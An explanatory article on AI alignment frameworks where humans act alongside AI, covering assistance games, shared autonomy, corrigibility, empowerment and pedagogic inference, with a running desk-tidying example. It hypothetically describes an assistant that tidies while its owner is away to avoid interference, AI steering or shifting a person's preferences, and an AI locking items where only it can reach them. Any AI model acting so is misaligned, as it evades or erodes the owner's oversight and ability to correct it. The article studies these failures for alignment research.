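# Alignment frameworks in which the human acts in the world alongside the AI

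## What changes when the human can act as well as give preferences

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it works for want. In many formal treatments, those people only supply information about their preferences. They rate an answer or pick the better of two, and a training procedure turns these judgments into an objective. In other work, the person also acts alongside the AI, in the same room, at the same controls, or on the same plan, so the outcome depends partly on what the person does. This can strengthen or weaken what a designer can promise about the AI.

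This work draws on several research traditions. In human-computer interaction, it goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). Licklider imagined people setting the goals and handling the rare situations no program covered, while computers did the routine work between decisions. Roboticists came to it through teleoperation, which means steering a machine from a distance, when they began adding automatic help to the operator's commands. In the 1990s, planning researchers built programs that planned transport routes with a manager.

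Worry about AI led alignment theory to consider humans who act alongside it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) open *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a warning that Norbert Wiener gave in 1960: before people rely on a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", they should make certain that its goal is the one they actually want. The warning applies when people cannot interfere effectively, so it matters a good deal how far they can. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive alignment strategy of the time, which was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, infer a reward function from it and train an AI to maximise that function. Under this strategy, the humans finish acting before the AI starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the human and the AI act in the same environment at the same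 time.

### States, actions and a second actor

Suppose a household robot can tidy a desk while its owner also works there. On the desk are a coffee cup, some old receipts and a spread of handwritten notes. The owner might want the notes filed, or might have laid them out in an order that matters and want them left alone. Only the owner knows which.

The vocabulary for such a problem comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, which Hadfield-Menell (2021) sets out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. A *state*, s, describes everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here means where the cup, the receipts and the notes are. An *action*, a, is something a player can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given what the player knows. The *reward* is a number that measures how well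 what happens matches the owner's wishes, and the *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

A *reward parameter*, θ, represents what the owner wants, which here is either "file the notes" or "leave them". The assistant does not know θ and has only a *belief*, a probability for each value, which it updates as it watches the owner. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, which here includes θ.

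That leaves the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each possible next state, s'. With one actor it reads

T(s' | s, a_AI)

and with two it reads

T(s' | s, a_H, a_AI)

where a_H is what the human does. Suppose the assistant starts moving the notes to the drawer. If the owner does nothing, the notes end up there with probability 1. If the owner puts a hand on them, the probability drops to, say, 0.1. The second function has an entry for each case. The first has room for one number, and a designer who knows that the owner objects half the time could fill it with the average, 0.55. The assistant then faces a desk on which filing the notes works a little more than half the time, much as if the drawer stuck.

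0.55 is a sound forecast as long as the owner's habits stay the same. But the average leaves out that the owner chooses to put a hand on the notes because of θ, and may choose differently after seeing how the assistant reacts. Earlier models with a hidden goal treated the person as part of the environment, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the main difference from their own model. An assistant built on an earlier model can still infer a goal by watching someone, but the model cannot represent a person who acts in order to teach.

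When the human and the AI both act, the best policy for each depends on the other's policy. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other player, and much of the theory is about which policy to hold fixed.

### Four ways for a human to take part

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, the human only judges what the AI produces. For example, an assistant produces two pictures of a tidied desk, the owner picks one, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce desks like it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the human in RLHF as "an exogenous source of feedback". A real owner could also open the drawer and take the notes out again, but the training set-up doesn't represent that, so the assistant gets no credit for leaving the drawer unlocked. The owner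 may also approve a picture of a bare desk and only find out later that the order of the notes is gone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that approval ratings tend to miss such downstream effects, and argues for models that cover the whole interaction.

In assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the human and the AI both act, and they share one reward whose parameters only the human knows. In the desk example, the owner can now hold the notes down, fetch them back from the drawer, or send the assistant away and tidy up alone. The assistant can learn from these actions, often without the owner meaning to teach it. Laidlaw and colleagues show an episode from the building game Minecraft in which the assistant has built the walls of a house too high. The human player breaks a single block, and the assistant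 infers the right height and removes the others. Similarly, the owner of the desk might take one page out of the drawer and see the assistant return the rest. Even a desk nobody is touching carries some information. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which a robot should probably leave lined up because somebody put effort into arranging them.

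It is a different matter if the owner cannot reach the desk at all, because of a paralysis for example, and works a robot arm with a joystick while the assistant sends commands to the same arm. This is *shared autonomy*, which *SAPS* (2026), a system for steering pretrained robot models, describes as a question of how control and effort divide between operator and machine. A simple arrangement is to blend the two commands:

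u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) sets α to 0 when the owner has full control and to 1 when the robot does. The owner now has to use the arm to prevent or repair anything. They can push the stick the other way, drive the arm back to the drawer for the notes, or use an *override*, an act that stops or replaces the AI's action. Working alone means α = 0, which may be slow and tiring. The assistant still learns from the stick movements where the owner is heading.

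Blending can also produce a bad action from two good commands. Suppose the coffee cup is in the way, and the owner steers to the left of it while the assistant steers to the right. Either path is fine, but their average goes straight through the cup. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describe this as a known drawback of blending: the system combines two decisions without evaluating the action it will execute. They use "shared autonomy" more broadly, to include a person and a robot wrapping gifts side by side, which physically resembles the case of the owner working at the desk. The narrower sense, one machine under two sets of commands, distinguishes shared control from working side by side.

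Finally, the owner and the assistant can work on a plan together. Suppose the assistant proposes to throw out the receipts, file the notes and wipe the surface. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising software agents, the user can edit such a list and must accept it before anything runs. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a document editor for researchers. Each step is assigned to either the user or the agent, and the user can take over steps, run them again or change the rest of the plan halfway through. Our owner could cross out "file the notes" or do that step themselves. Mistakes are easiest to prevent at this stage because the notes have not moved yet. But the owner can only catch what the plan's wording reveals, and a step called "clear the surface" may include the notes without mentioning them. The assistant learns from the edit only if it applies the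 change to the next evening's plan.

Work of this last kind is *mixed-initiative*, meaning that either side may start a step, take it over or hand it back. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* builds its principles around an early example, a scheduling program called LookOut. LookOut estimated from an email how likely the reader was to want an appointment, then drafted an entry, asked the reader, or waited. The reader could call up LookOut, dismiss it or correct the entry. A tidying assistant can likewise draft a change to the notes, ask, or wait.

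Findings from one of these settings do not automatically apply to another. For example, knowing a good value of α does not show someone how to edit a plan. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five kinds of team, which made them doubt how far insights from one paper apply to another.

### Five guarantees

The most ambitious thing to ask for is *optimality*, the highest reward that the two players could get together, or failing that low *regret*, the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats over T rounds and define what they call assistance regret. In its simplest form it is

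max over (π_H, π_AI) of Σ r(π_H, π_AI; θ_t) − Σ r(what the players actually did; θ_t)

where π_H and π_AI are the two policies, r is the reward for a round, θ_t is what the human wants in round t, and both sums run over all T rounds. The benchmark is the best *pair* of policies in hindsight. So regret can come from the human's side as well, from an owner who gives unhelpful hints for instance, and an assistant that responds perfectly to a clumsy partner may still be part of a team with high regret.

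A weaker requirement is that the pair does no worse than the human alone. For example, a pair could score one point for each of ten evenings on which the desk ends up as the owner wanted. If the best pair of policies would score 10, the owner alone scores 9, and the owner and assistant together score 8, their regret is only 2, but the owner would have been better off without help. Zero regret rules this out if the assistant has the option of doing nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the human-alone baseline directly. Their simulated builder, working alone, completed about 71% of a house with about 200 block placements and removals. Because the builder is a model of a human, the accuracy of the comparison depends on the accuracy of that model.

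Hadfield-Menell gives an example of how assistance can fall below the baseline. A robot makes coffee to order and learns to correct its owner's sleepy mistakes. The owner usually picks high-calorie drinks but sometimes picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model doesn't include this budget, so the robot comes to treat the lighter drinks as errors and makes only the high-calorie ones.

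*Safety* concerns particular bad outcomes, however good the total. The designer names states that must not occur, such as coffee on the laptop, and bounds the probability of reaching them. With two actors, someone also has to decide what the bound covers. An assistant's designer can hardly promise that the owner will never knock over the cup. But checking each player's command separately is not enough, as the blending example shows.

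*Corrigibility* is the property that a human can effectively correct, redirect or stop the AI. It would be natural to think that a person who works right next to the robot has this automatically. They don't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks, with two possible target shapes. The robot interprets each human move as if the person were building alone. If it starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, the human is stuck: put the next block on top and the robot adds one at the side, put it at the side and the robot adds one on top, and both ways lead to the same wrong shape. The human has a free choice of moves and no influence over the result. (There is no off switch in this game. Adding one would let the human stop the robot, but not get the right shape out of it.)

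The last guarantee is that assistance *preserves the human's own ability to act*. This includes control over what happens next, usually measured by *empowerment*, which is roughly how much difference a person's actions can make to the states that follow. The block-builder has no empowerment over the final shape. The guarantee also covers the state the person is left in after the interaction. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) models a series of interactions in which each one changes the state the human brings to the next, and keeps the quality of the present output separate from that later state. For example, the desk may be tidy every evening while its owner gradually loses track of where anything is. As the owner gets worse at managing the desk, the baseline of the human alone becomes easier for the assistant to beat. A designer who wants both guarantees therefore has to fix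 the baseline at the owner's ability before the help began.

### Why human action cuts both ways

An assistant can risk more mistakes when the human can also act. If it is unsure what to do with its owner's notes, it can leave them for the owner to deal with, and if it misfiles them, the owner can retrieve them. This doesn't work if the assistant shreds the notes or the owner never looks. So the owner can help a lot, but only with errors that somebody notices and can undo. Each time the owner fixes an error, the assistant also gets evidence about θ, the owner's preferences.

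The assistant's actions now also affect the owner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) contains an extreme version, in which only the human's action changes the world and the AI's action changes the human's mental state, so the AI can achieve things only through the human. The desk is a milder case. Filing the notes succeeds with probability 0.55 on average, and with probability 1 when the owner's hand doesn't come down. Suppose the assistant wrongly puts 90% of its belief on "file the notes" and treats the hand as friction. Its best policy is then to tidy while the owner is out of the room, which looks a lot like evasion even though the assistant has no ill will. An assistant that treats the hand as evidence has a reason to tidy while the owner is there.

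Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on the true reward rather than on somebody's approval. That seems right about flattering a rater. Assistance games do less to prevent bad steering of a partner, because the assistant has no access to the true reward while it acts. It maximises expected reward under its belief about the true reward, so if that belief is wrong, it steers the partner wrongly.

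What the AI infers from a person's actions depends heavily on its *human model*, the assumption it makes about how a person with a given goal chooses actions. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* human, whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes still occur. Hadfield-Menell notes that enough data will reveal how the physical environment works, but no amount of behaviour will reveal a person's goal without an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. For example, if the notes lie untouched for a week, the owner may want them exactly there or may have been busy.

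How much harm an AI can do by misreading a human's actions depends on whether those actions do anything besides send signals. Hadfield-Menell considers a person who is still learning how rewarding each of several options is, and whose choices affect the world only through the robot that watches them. The person can use a code: stay with an option if it just gave a reward, and switch if it did not. A robot that reads the code correctly can match the best possible learner. One that assumes the reverse code can reduce the reward to the minimum, and it cannot tell from the behaviour alone which code the person is using. Hadfield-Menell suggests that assistance may be more robust where human actions at least sometimes affect the reward directly. For example, an owner who carries notes back to their place sends the assistant a message, but also puts the notes where they want them, whatever code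 the assistant assumes.

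## Assistance games: two players, one reward, one hidden goal

Assistance games began as a response to the naive strategy of inferring a reward function from human behaviour and then maximising it. Methods for inferring the reward function, known as *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), assume that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that infers people want coffee in the morning, and adopts their reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. A simple fix is to give the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently, which is a poor way to teach a robot. A good teacher would explain the steps of making coffee, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try,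 even if the first cups are undrinkable, but IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game, in the 2016 definition, consists of:

- S, the set of world states. Both players see the current state.
- A_H and A_AI, the actions open to the human and to the AI. These can be quite different.
- T(s' | s, a_H, a_AI), the transition function with two actors.
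- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them is the true θ. It stays the same throughout the game, and only the human observes it.
- r(s, a_H, a_AI; θ), the reward, which is the same number for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know these probabilities.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

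The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees both, but the AI sees only the state. At each step, the two players observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. They then see each other's action and receive the same reward, and the next state is drawn from T. The AI's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the AI can't infer θ from the rewards it receives and has to learn from what the human does.

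Later versions change the timing. In the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human moves first in each turn and the robot sees the move before it replies. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, each round is a single exchange in which the human's policy maps θ to an action and the assistant's policy maps that action to a reply.

The human teaches and the AI learns because they share a reward, not because the definition requires it. If the AI would do more good by knowing θ, the human has a reason to give something up now to inform it, and the AI has a reason to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. The AI in an assistance game has no desires of its own and differs from the human only in not knowing θ.

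### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard at first because the game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a problem in which several actors share a reward and each sees things the others don't. General methods for solving Dec-POMDPs take time that grows doubly exponentially, because each actor must track what the others may have seen, what they believe in turn, and so on.

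Assistance games escape this because the AI sees nothing that the human doesn't see, and the human's only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a construction by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis in which a coordinator sees everything that both players see, doesn't know θ, and gives both of them instructions. The coordinator can name an action for the AI. The right action for the human depends on θ, so the coordinator gives the human a *decision rule*, a table with one action for each possible θ. On the desk, the rule might be "if you want the notes filed, wipe the table; if you want them left, put your hand on them". The human looks up their own θ and acts. The coordinator sees the action and, since it wrote the rule, can work out what the action implies about θ.

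The coordinator is now the only decision-maker, and the hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A desk with 100 possible arrangements and two possible goals, for example, gives 200. Moving from two players to one doesn't rule out any strategy the two players could have used. The coordinator knows the whole shared history, so it can write into the table what the human would have done for each θ at this point, and the human then does what they would have done anyway.

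The second result is that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI looks only at the current state and its belief about θ, while the human looks at these and at θ itself. This follows because an optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the AI has it, the rest of the history doesn't help it decide. If the owner moved the notes twice on Monday and once on Tuesday, the assistant can forget those details once it has updated its belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the human can also track the AI's belief, because both players know P₀ and saw every move.

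The human also needs to follow it, because the update depends on the human's whole policy:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π_H(a_H | s, belief; θ)

Suppose the assistant starts at 50–50 between "file" and "leave", and the owner puts a hand on the notes. If owners do this only when they want the notes left, the assistant's belief in "leave" rises to 1. If they do it with probability 0.6 when they want the notes left and 0.3 when they want them filed (to straighten the pile, say), the belief rises to two-thirds. If they do it equally often either way, the belief stays at one half. The assistant sees the same gesture in all three cases, but the right update depends on what the owner would have done with another θ, which the assistant never sees.

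The number of options the coordinator must consider grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. At each step it chooses among |A_AI| × |A_H|^|Θ| combinations of an AI action and a human decision rule. With four actions each, that is 64 combinations for two goals and over four million for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the human's full information about the game. POMDPs are still hard to solve, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that finding the best pair of policies is much easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP.

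### Why the best pair does not solve the game

The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In practice there is no coordinator, and a real owner hasn't agreed on a decision rule with the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing both policies centrally assumes somebody can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the result might help to train people to be better teachers.

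Two players who each adjust to the other don't always find the best pair of policies, as an example from Hadfield-Menell shows. A person demonstrates a route on a map where two routes are equally good. The person either likes lava or hates it, but this map offers no way to show which. Later, the robot has to choose between a map with lava and a map without it. If the person picks a route by tossing a coin, the route carries no information and the robot can only guess. The person has no reason to stop tossing the coin, because the robot ignores the choice. Each policy is a best response to the other, but the pair is still worse than it could be.

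A better pair would use a code in which the left route means "likes lava" and the right route means "hates lava". The opposite code works just as well. If the person uses one code and the robot the other, each is playing their half of an optimal pair, but the robot picks the wrong map every time.

So optimality in an assistance game is a property of the human's and the AI's policies together, but a developer supplies only the AI's. The usual approach is to assume a fixed policy for the human and compute the AI's best response to it, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. The developer can then promise that the AI does as well as possible with a person who follows that policy.

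### Paperclips and staples

An example from the 2016 paper is small enough to solve by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human acts first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

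Suppose first that the human acts as if the robot weren't there. They make two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each when it is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*. The robot's best response is to do IRL. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, since the robot will learn nothing more, it should act on its average estimate of the reward, here θ = 0.25. At that value 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

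Now take a human with θ = 0.49, who cares almost equally about the two but very slightly prefers staples. Against this robot, their options are:

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. The expert demonstration is accurate, since this person does prefer staples, but the robot infers a much stronger preference than they have.

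The same sums give the human's best choice for every θ. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot learns that the human plays like this, it has no reason to change its replies, so the two policies are in equilibrium. The example proves a theorem. Write π_E for the expert's policy and br(π) for a best response to π. Then there are games in which

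br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E

When the robot plays its best response to an expert, the human does better by not acting like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption of expert behavior in order to be helpful.

Teaching adds about 9% to the total at θ = 0.49, but much less when averaged over all values of θ. The pair earns an average of 69.00 with an expert and 69.27 with a teacher. This is nearly all the possible gain, since a robot that could read θ directly would raise the average to only 69.28. The human doesn't have to convey θ exactly, because the robot has three actions to choose between and the human has three actions with which to indicate the right one.

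The result also depends on how little the human can make. Two items are very few compared with 90, so the human gives up little by using them as a message. If the human could instead make 100 items of one kind or 50 of each, the range in which they make equal numbers of each would shrink to between 0.474 and 0.526. The more a person's actions achieve by themselves, the more that person gives up by choosing an action for what it tells the AI.

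### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, on a grid where some places are worth more than others. For the first half of the game a simulated human steers while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward depends on either 3 or 10 features, each a smooth bump around a point that both players know, and θ sets how good or bad each bump is. The robot runs a standard form of IRL throughout. The researchers drew 500 reward parameters at random and tried two human policies on each: an expert, and a teacher that picks the route τ with the highest value of

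φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is how much of each feature the route collects, and φ_θ is how much of each the robot would expect on average from someone with that θ. The first term rewards a good route, the second penalises a misleading one, and η sets the balance between them.

In the paper's illustrated example, the expert heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The teacher visits both good areas. With 3 features, the robot's regret relative to knowing θ was 11.3 after learning from an expert and 0.2 after learning from a teacher. With 10 features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3.

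These figures measure only how well the robot does on its own afterwards, so they leave out any reward the teacher gave up during the demonstration. The teacher was also a program that knew which algorithm the robot was running, so the experiment is weak evidence about people. It does confirm that an unchanged robot can learn far more from the same number of steps if the teacher takes its learning into account. The experiment was small, as was typical at the time. Laidlaw and colleagues count about ten or fewer possible reward parameters in most of the earlier small games, and about 10^400 in their own Minecraft game.

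### Learning first, or learning while acting

In both examples the human stops acting before the robot starts. This makes proofs easier but excludes cases where both act at once, such as when the owner opens the drawer while the assistant is still filing. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, examines what changes when the two overlap, and Shah discussed the argument on the podcast TalkRL. The paper compares two designs. In *reward learning*, one module interacts with the human and estimates the reward, possibly with probabilities, and a separate module acts to maximise it. In *assistance*, a single planner does both.

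To define the assistance planner, Shah and colleagues fix the human's policy. They treat θ as a part of the state that the AI can't see and fold the human's behaviour into the way the world works:

T'(s' | s, a_AI; θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s; θ) · T(s' | s, a_H, a_AI)

where the sum runs over the human's actions. Recall the designer who summed up an objecting owner in a single number, a 0.55 chance that the filing succeeds. Here the number splits in two: 1 if the owner wants the notes filed, and 0.1 if not. The assistant can now tell the owner's hand from a sticky drawer.

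This is again a POMDP, and it is smaller than the coordinator's because it doesn't involve choosing a decision rule for the human. But the human is again part of the environment, as in the earlier hidden-goal models, so the modelled owner can react to what the assistant does to the desk but can't deliberately teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell calls this kind of model useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways".

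Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. An assistance planner can therefore do anything a reward learner can, and more.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes that first, asks Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finishes the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because its acting module has no action for asking Alice and its learning module can't bake. Shah argues that alternating between the modules, as people often suggest, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't work either. The modules still work separately, so while the robot is acting, it plans as though its current guess about what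 Alice wants were final.

The robot in this plan acts before it knows what Alice wants, and holds back only where her answer matters. Suppose the tidying assistant is 70% sure that the owner wants the receipts shredded. Handling them correctly is worth 10 points now or 9 points tonight, when the owner will be home, and handling them wrongly is worth nothing. Shredding now is worth 7 points on average and waiting to ask is worth 9, so an assistance planner waits. It would shred immediately only if it were more than 90% sure. A planner that doesn't expect to learn anything tonight compares 7 with 6.3, the value of acting on the same guess later, and shreds now. Both planners are equally unsure about θ, but only the assistance planner has a reason to wait, because it expects the owner to come home and answer.

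*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) turns this into a general result for games in which the AI learns the full reward function at some later time t and can learn nothing before then. The best behaviour up to that time maximises

expected reward before t + γ^t × the average, over all θ, of the best value the AI could still get from the state it is in at t

The second term stops the assistant from shredding the receipts, because shredding them would leave it able to serve only one of the two possible goals. However, the term protects the AI's own options, which does not necessarily preserve the human's ability to act. If the assistant locks the receipts in a drawer that only it can open, no options are lost under the formula, even though the owner can no longer get at the receipts.

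A robot that plans while it learns also asks better questions. Shah imagines a household robot that is only trying to find out θ. It asks when its owner likes to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens came from Mars, because all three answers reveal the owner's preferences. A robot that also plans can see that the answer about aliens is unlikely to affect anything it does, and leave that question until it becomes relevant. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same case for an assistant that gives advice. Such an assistant has to learn about a person's biases as well as their rewards, and can concentrate on whatever affects its next decisions.

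Finally, an assistance planner can learn from someone while helping them with the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A system that has to learn before it helps would need to watch her make a whole pie, and could only help with the next one.

Shah and colleagues deliberately study ideal agents. They ask whether the optimal behaviour is what people would want, and leave aside how to compute it, which generally means updating a probability for every reward function a person might have. Their argument seems convincing for such agents, and it shows that nearly all the gains depend on a human who is still around to answer questions, carry on working or step in. Conversely, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* notes that a system that makes decisions in a person's place has to be more risk-averse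 than one that advises, because it cannot rely on the person to prevent its mistakes.

### What sharing a reward buys, and what it takes for granted

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) says that machines built on these principles "behave cautiously and defer to humans", let people switch them off, and are provably beneficial, but only "under some conditions".

If the AI can choose to do nothing, an optimal pair does at least as well as the human alone on average over P₀, but individual people can still lose. Suppose nine owners in ten want their notes filed and gain 1 point when they find it done, while the tenth loses 5. If the assistant has to decide before its owner gets home, filing gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points on average. The optimal assistant therefore files, and the tenth owner would have been better off without it. If that owner could put the notes back in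 order with a little work and lose only 0.5 points, the average gain would rise to 0.85, and the assistant would have even more reason to file first and leave the repair to its owner. Safety is also judged on average. A spilled cup counts as a low reward multiplied by its probability, and the definition doesn't rule it out, however bad it is.

A shared reward also makes the AI look for ways to complement the human. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with autocomplete tools such as Copilot, which predict what the user would do next. In the office example, a robot that imitated the human would make two staples.

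This approach depends on several assumptions. The reduction to one planner requires that the AI has no information the human lacks. An assistant that has read every email in the house knows things its owner doesn't, so the owner can no longer work out what it believes. P₀ must also give some probability to what the person really wants, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Finally, the AI needs an accurate model of the human. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* criticises earlier assistance models on this point because they assume that everything about a person except the reward function, including their biases, is known in advance.

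The definition also assumes that θ is fixed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it vary between rounds, but they require the whole sequence to be set before the game begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. They prove that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance. But an owner may come to prefer a bare desk after getting used to one, partly because of the assistant. If θ can change in response to the AI, a high shared reward might mean either that the AI served the owner's wishes or that it shifted them towards something easier to provide.

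The largest assumption is in the first line of the definition, which gives both players the same reward. In theory, this makes the AI care about θ. But a developer who trains a neural network on assistance games knows only that the network earned a high reward in those games. The developer still has to find out whether it will keep treating θ as unknown, and keep working for it, in a house it has never seen.

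## What the AI can infer from human actions and corrections

In the desk examples, the assistant was given the probability that its owner would make each gesture under each goal. A real assistant gets these probabilities from its model of the human, and the right model depends on why people act. An owner who puts a cup back on the shelf may just want it there. An owner who also wants to teach the assistant where cups go may wait until it is watching. The assistant can learn something from the timing only if the owner is teaching.

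Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, work out what a robot should infer from people who teach in this way. They call a person *pedagogic* if the person considers what the robot will learn from each action, and a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets actions with that in mind. In their simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human does nothing. A robot that reads actions literally doesn't realize that the human wants soup. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and switches to soup.

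Stating this precisely leads to a circle:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_AI; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_AI; θ))

new b(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_AI; θ) · b(θ)

Here b is the robot's belief and β sets how reliably the human picks the better action. Q is the total reward the pair can expect, including reward from what the robot does after its belief changes. So the value of an action depends on what the robot will infer from it, the inference depends on how likely the human was to choose the action, and that likelihood depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the game to find a human policy and a belief update that are consistent with each other. They took the idea from a cognitive science model of teachers and learners.

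With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time when the human acted to teach the robot, and 46% of the time when the human acted like an expert working alone and the robot interpreted the actions accordingly. At β = 1, where the human makes many mistakes, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated humans always behaved as the robot assumed, so these results show how much teaching can help if people really do teach.

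More than one code can be consistent, as with the left and right routes on the lava map. Fisac and colleagues note that people usually settle on the most obvious one, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object, and that a robot would have to do the same.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop the circle after four steps. They use the block game described earlier, in which a robot can leave a human unable to get the right shape. The game starts with two stacked blocks. The human adds a block, then the robot adds one. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

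The four steps are four imagined players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- The *solo human* builds as if the robot weren't there, and picks at random between equally good moves.
- The *literal robot* assumes it is watching a solo human.
- The *teaching human* expects to play with the literal robot, and picks the move that gets the best result from it.
- The *pragmatic robot* assumes it is watching a teaching human.

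A solo human who wants the low shape always puts the next block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time. Suppose the literal robot starts with belief b in the low shape and sees a block go to the side. By Bayes' rule,

new belief in "low" = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the robot's new belief in the low shape is one third. The tall shape is still twice as likely under that belief, so the robot completes the tall one. Placing a block on top instead would make the robot certain of the tall shape, so neither move gets the low shape for a human who wants it.

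Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. More careful play by the human can't raise it, because the formula already assumes a human who never makes a mistake. The new belief reaches one half only if b was at least one third to begin with. A ceiling appears whenever every good solo move for one goal is also a good solo move for another. In general, if the human's goal has k equally good solo moves and the rival goal has m, including all of those k, one move can raise the belief to at most

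m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

The robot learns nothing if both goals have the same good moves, as they do for the first block on an empty table.

The teaching human breaks the tie between the two orders of building the tall shape. In this calculation, the literal robot that the human imagines is slightly erratic: it usually picks the better reply but sometimes the worse one. If b is 0.2 and the robot's rationality parameter is 1, the human can expect these rewards:

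| Human's move | Human wants low | Human wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

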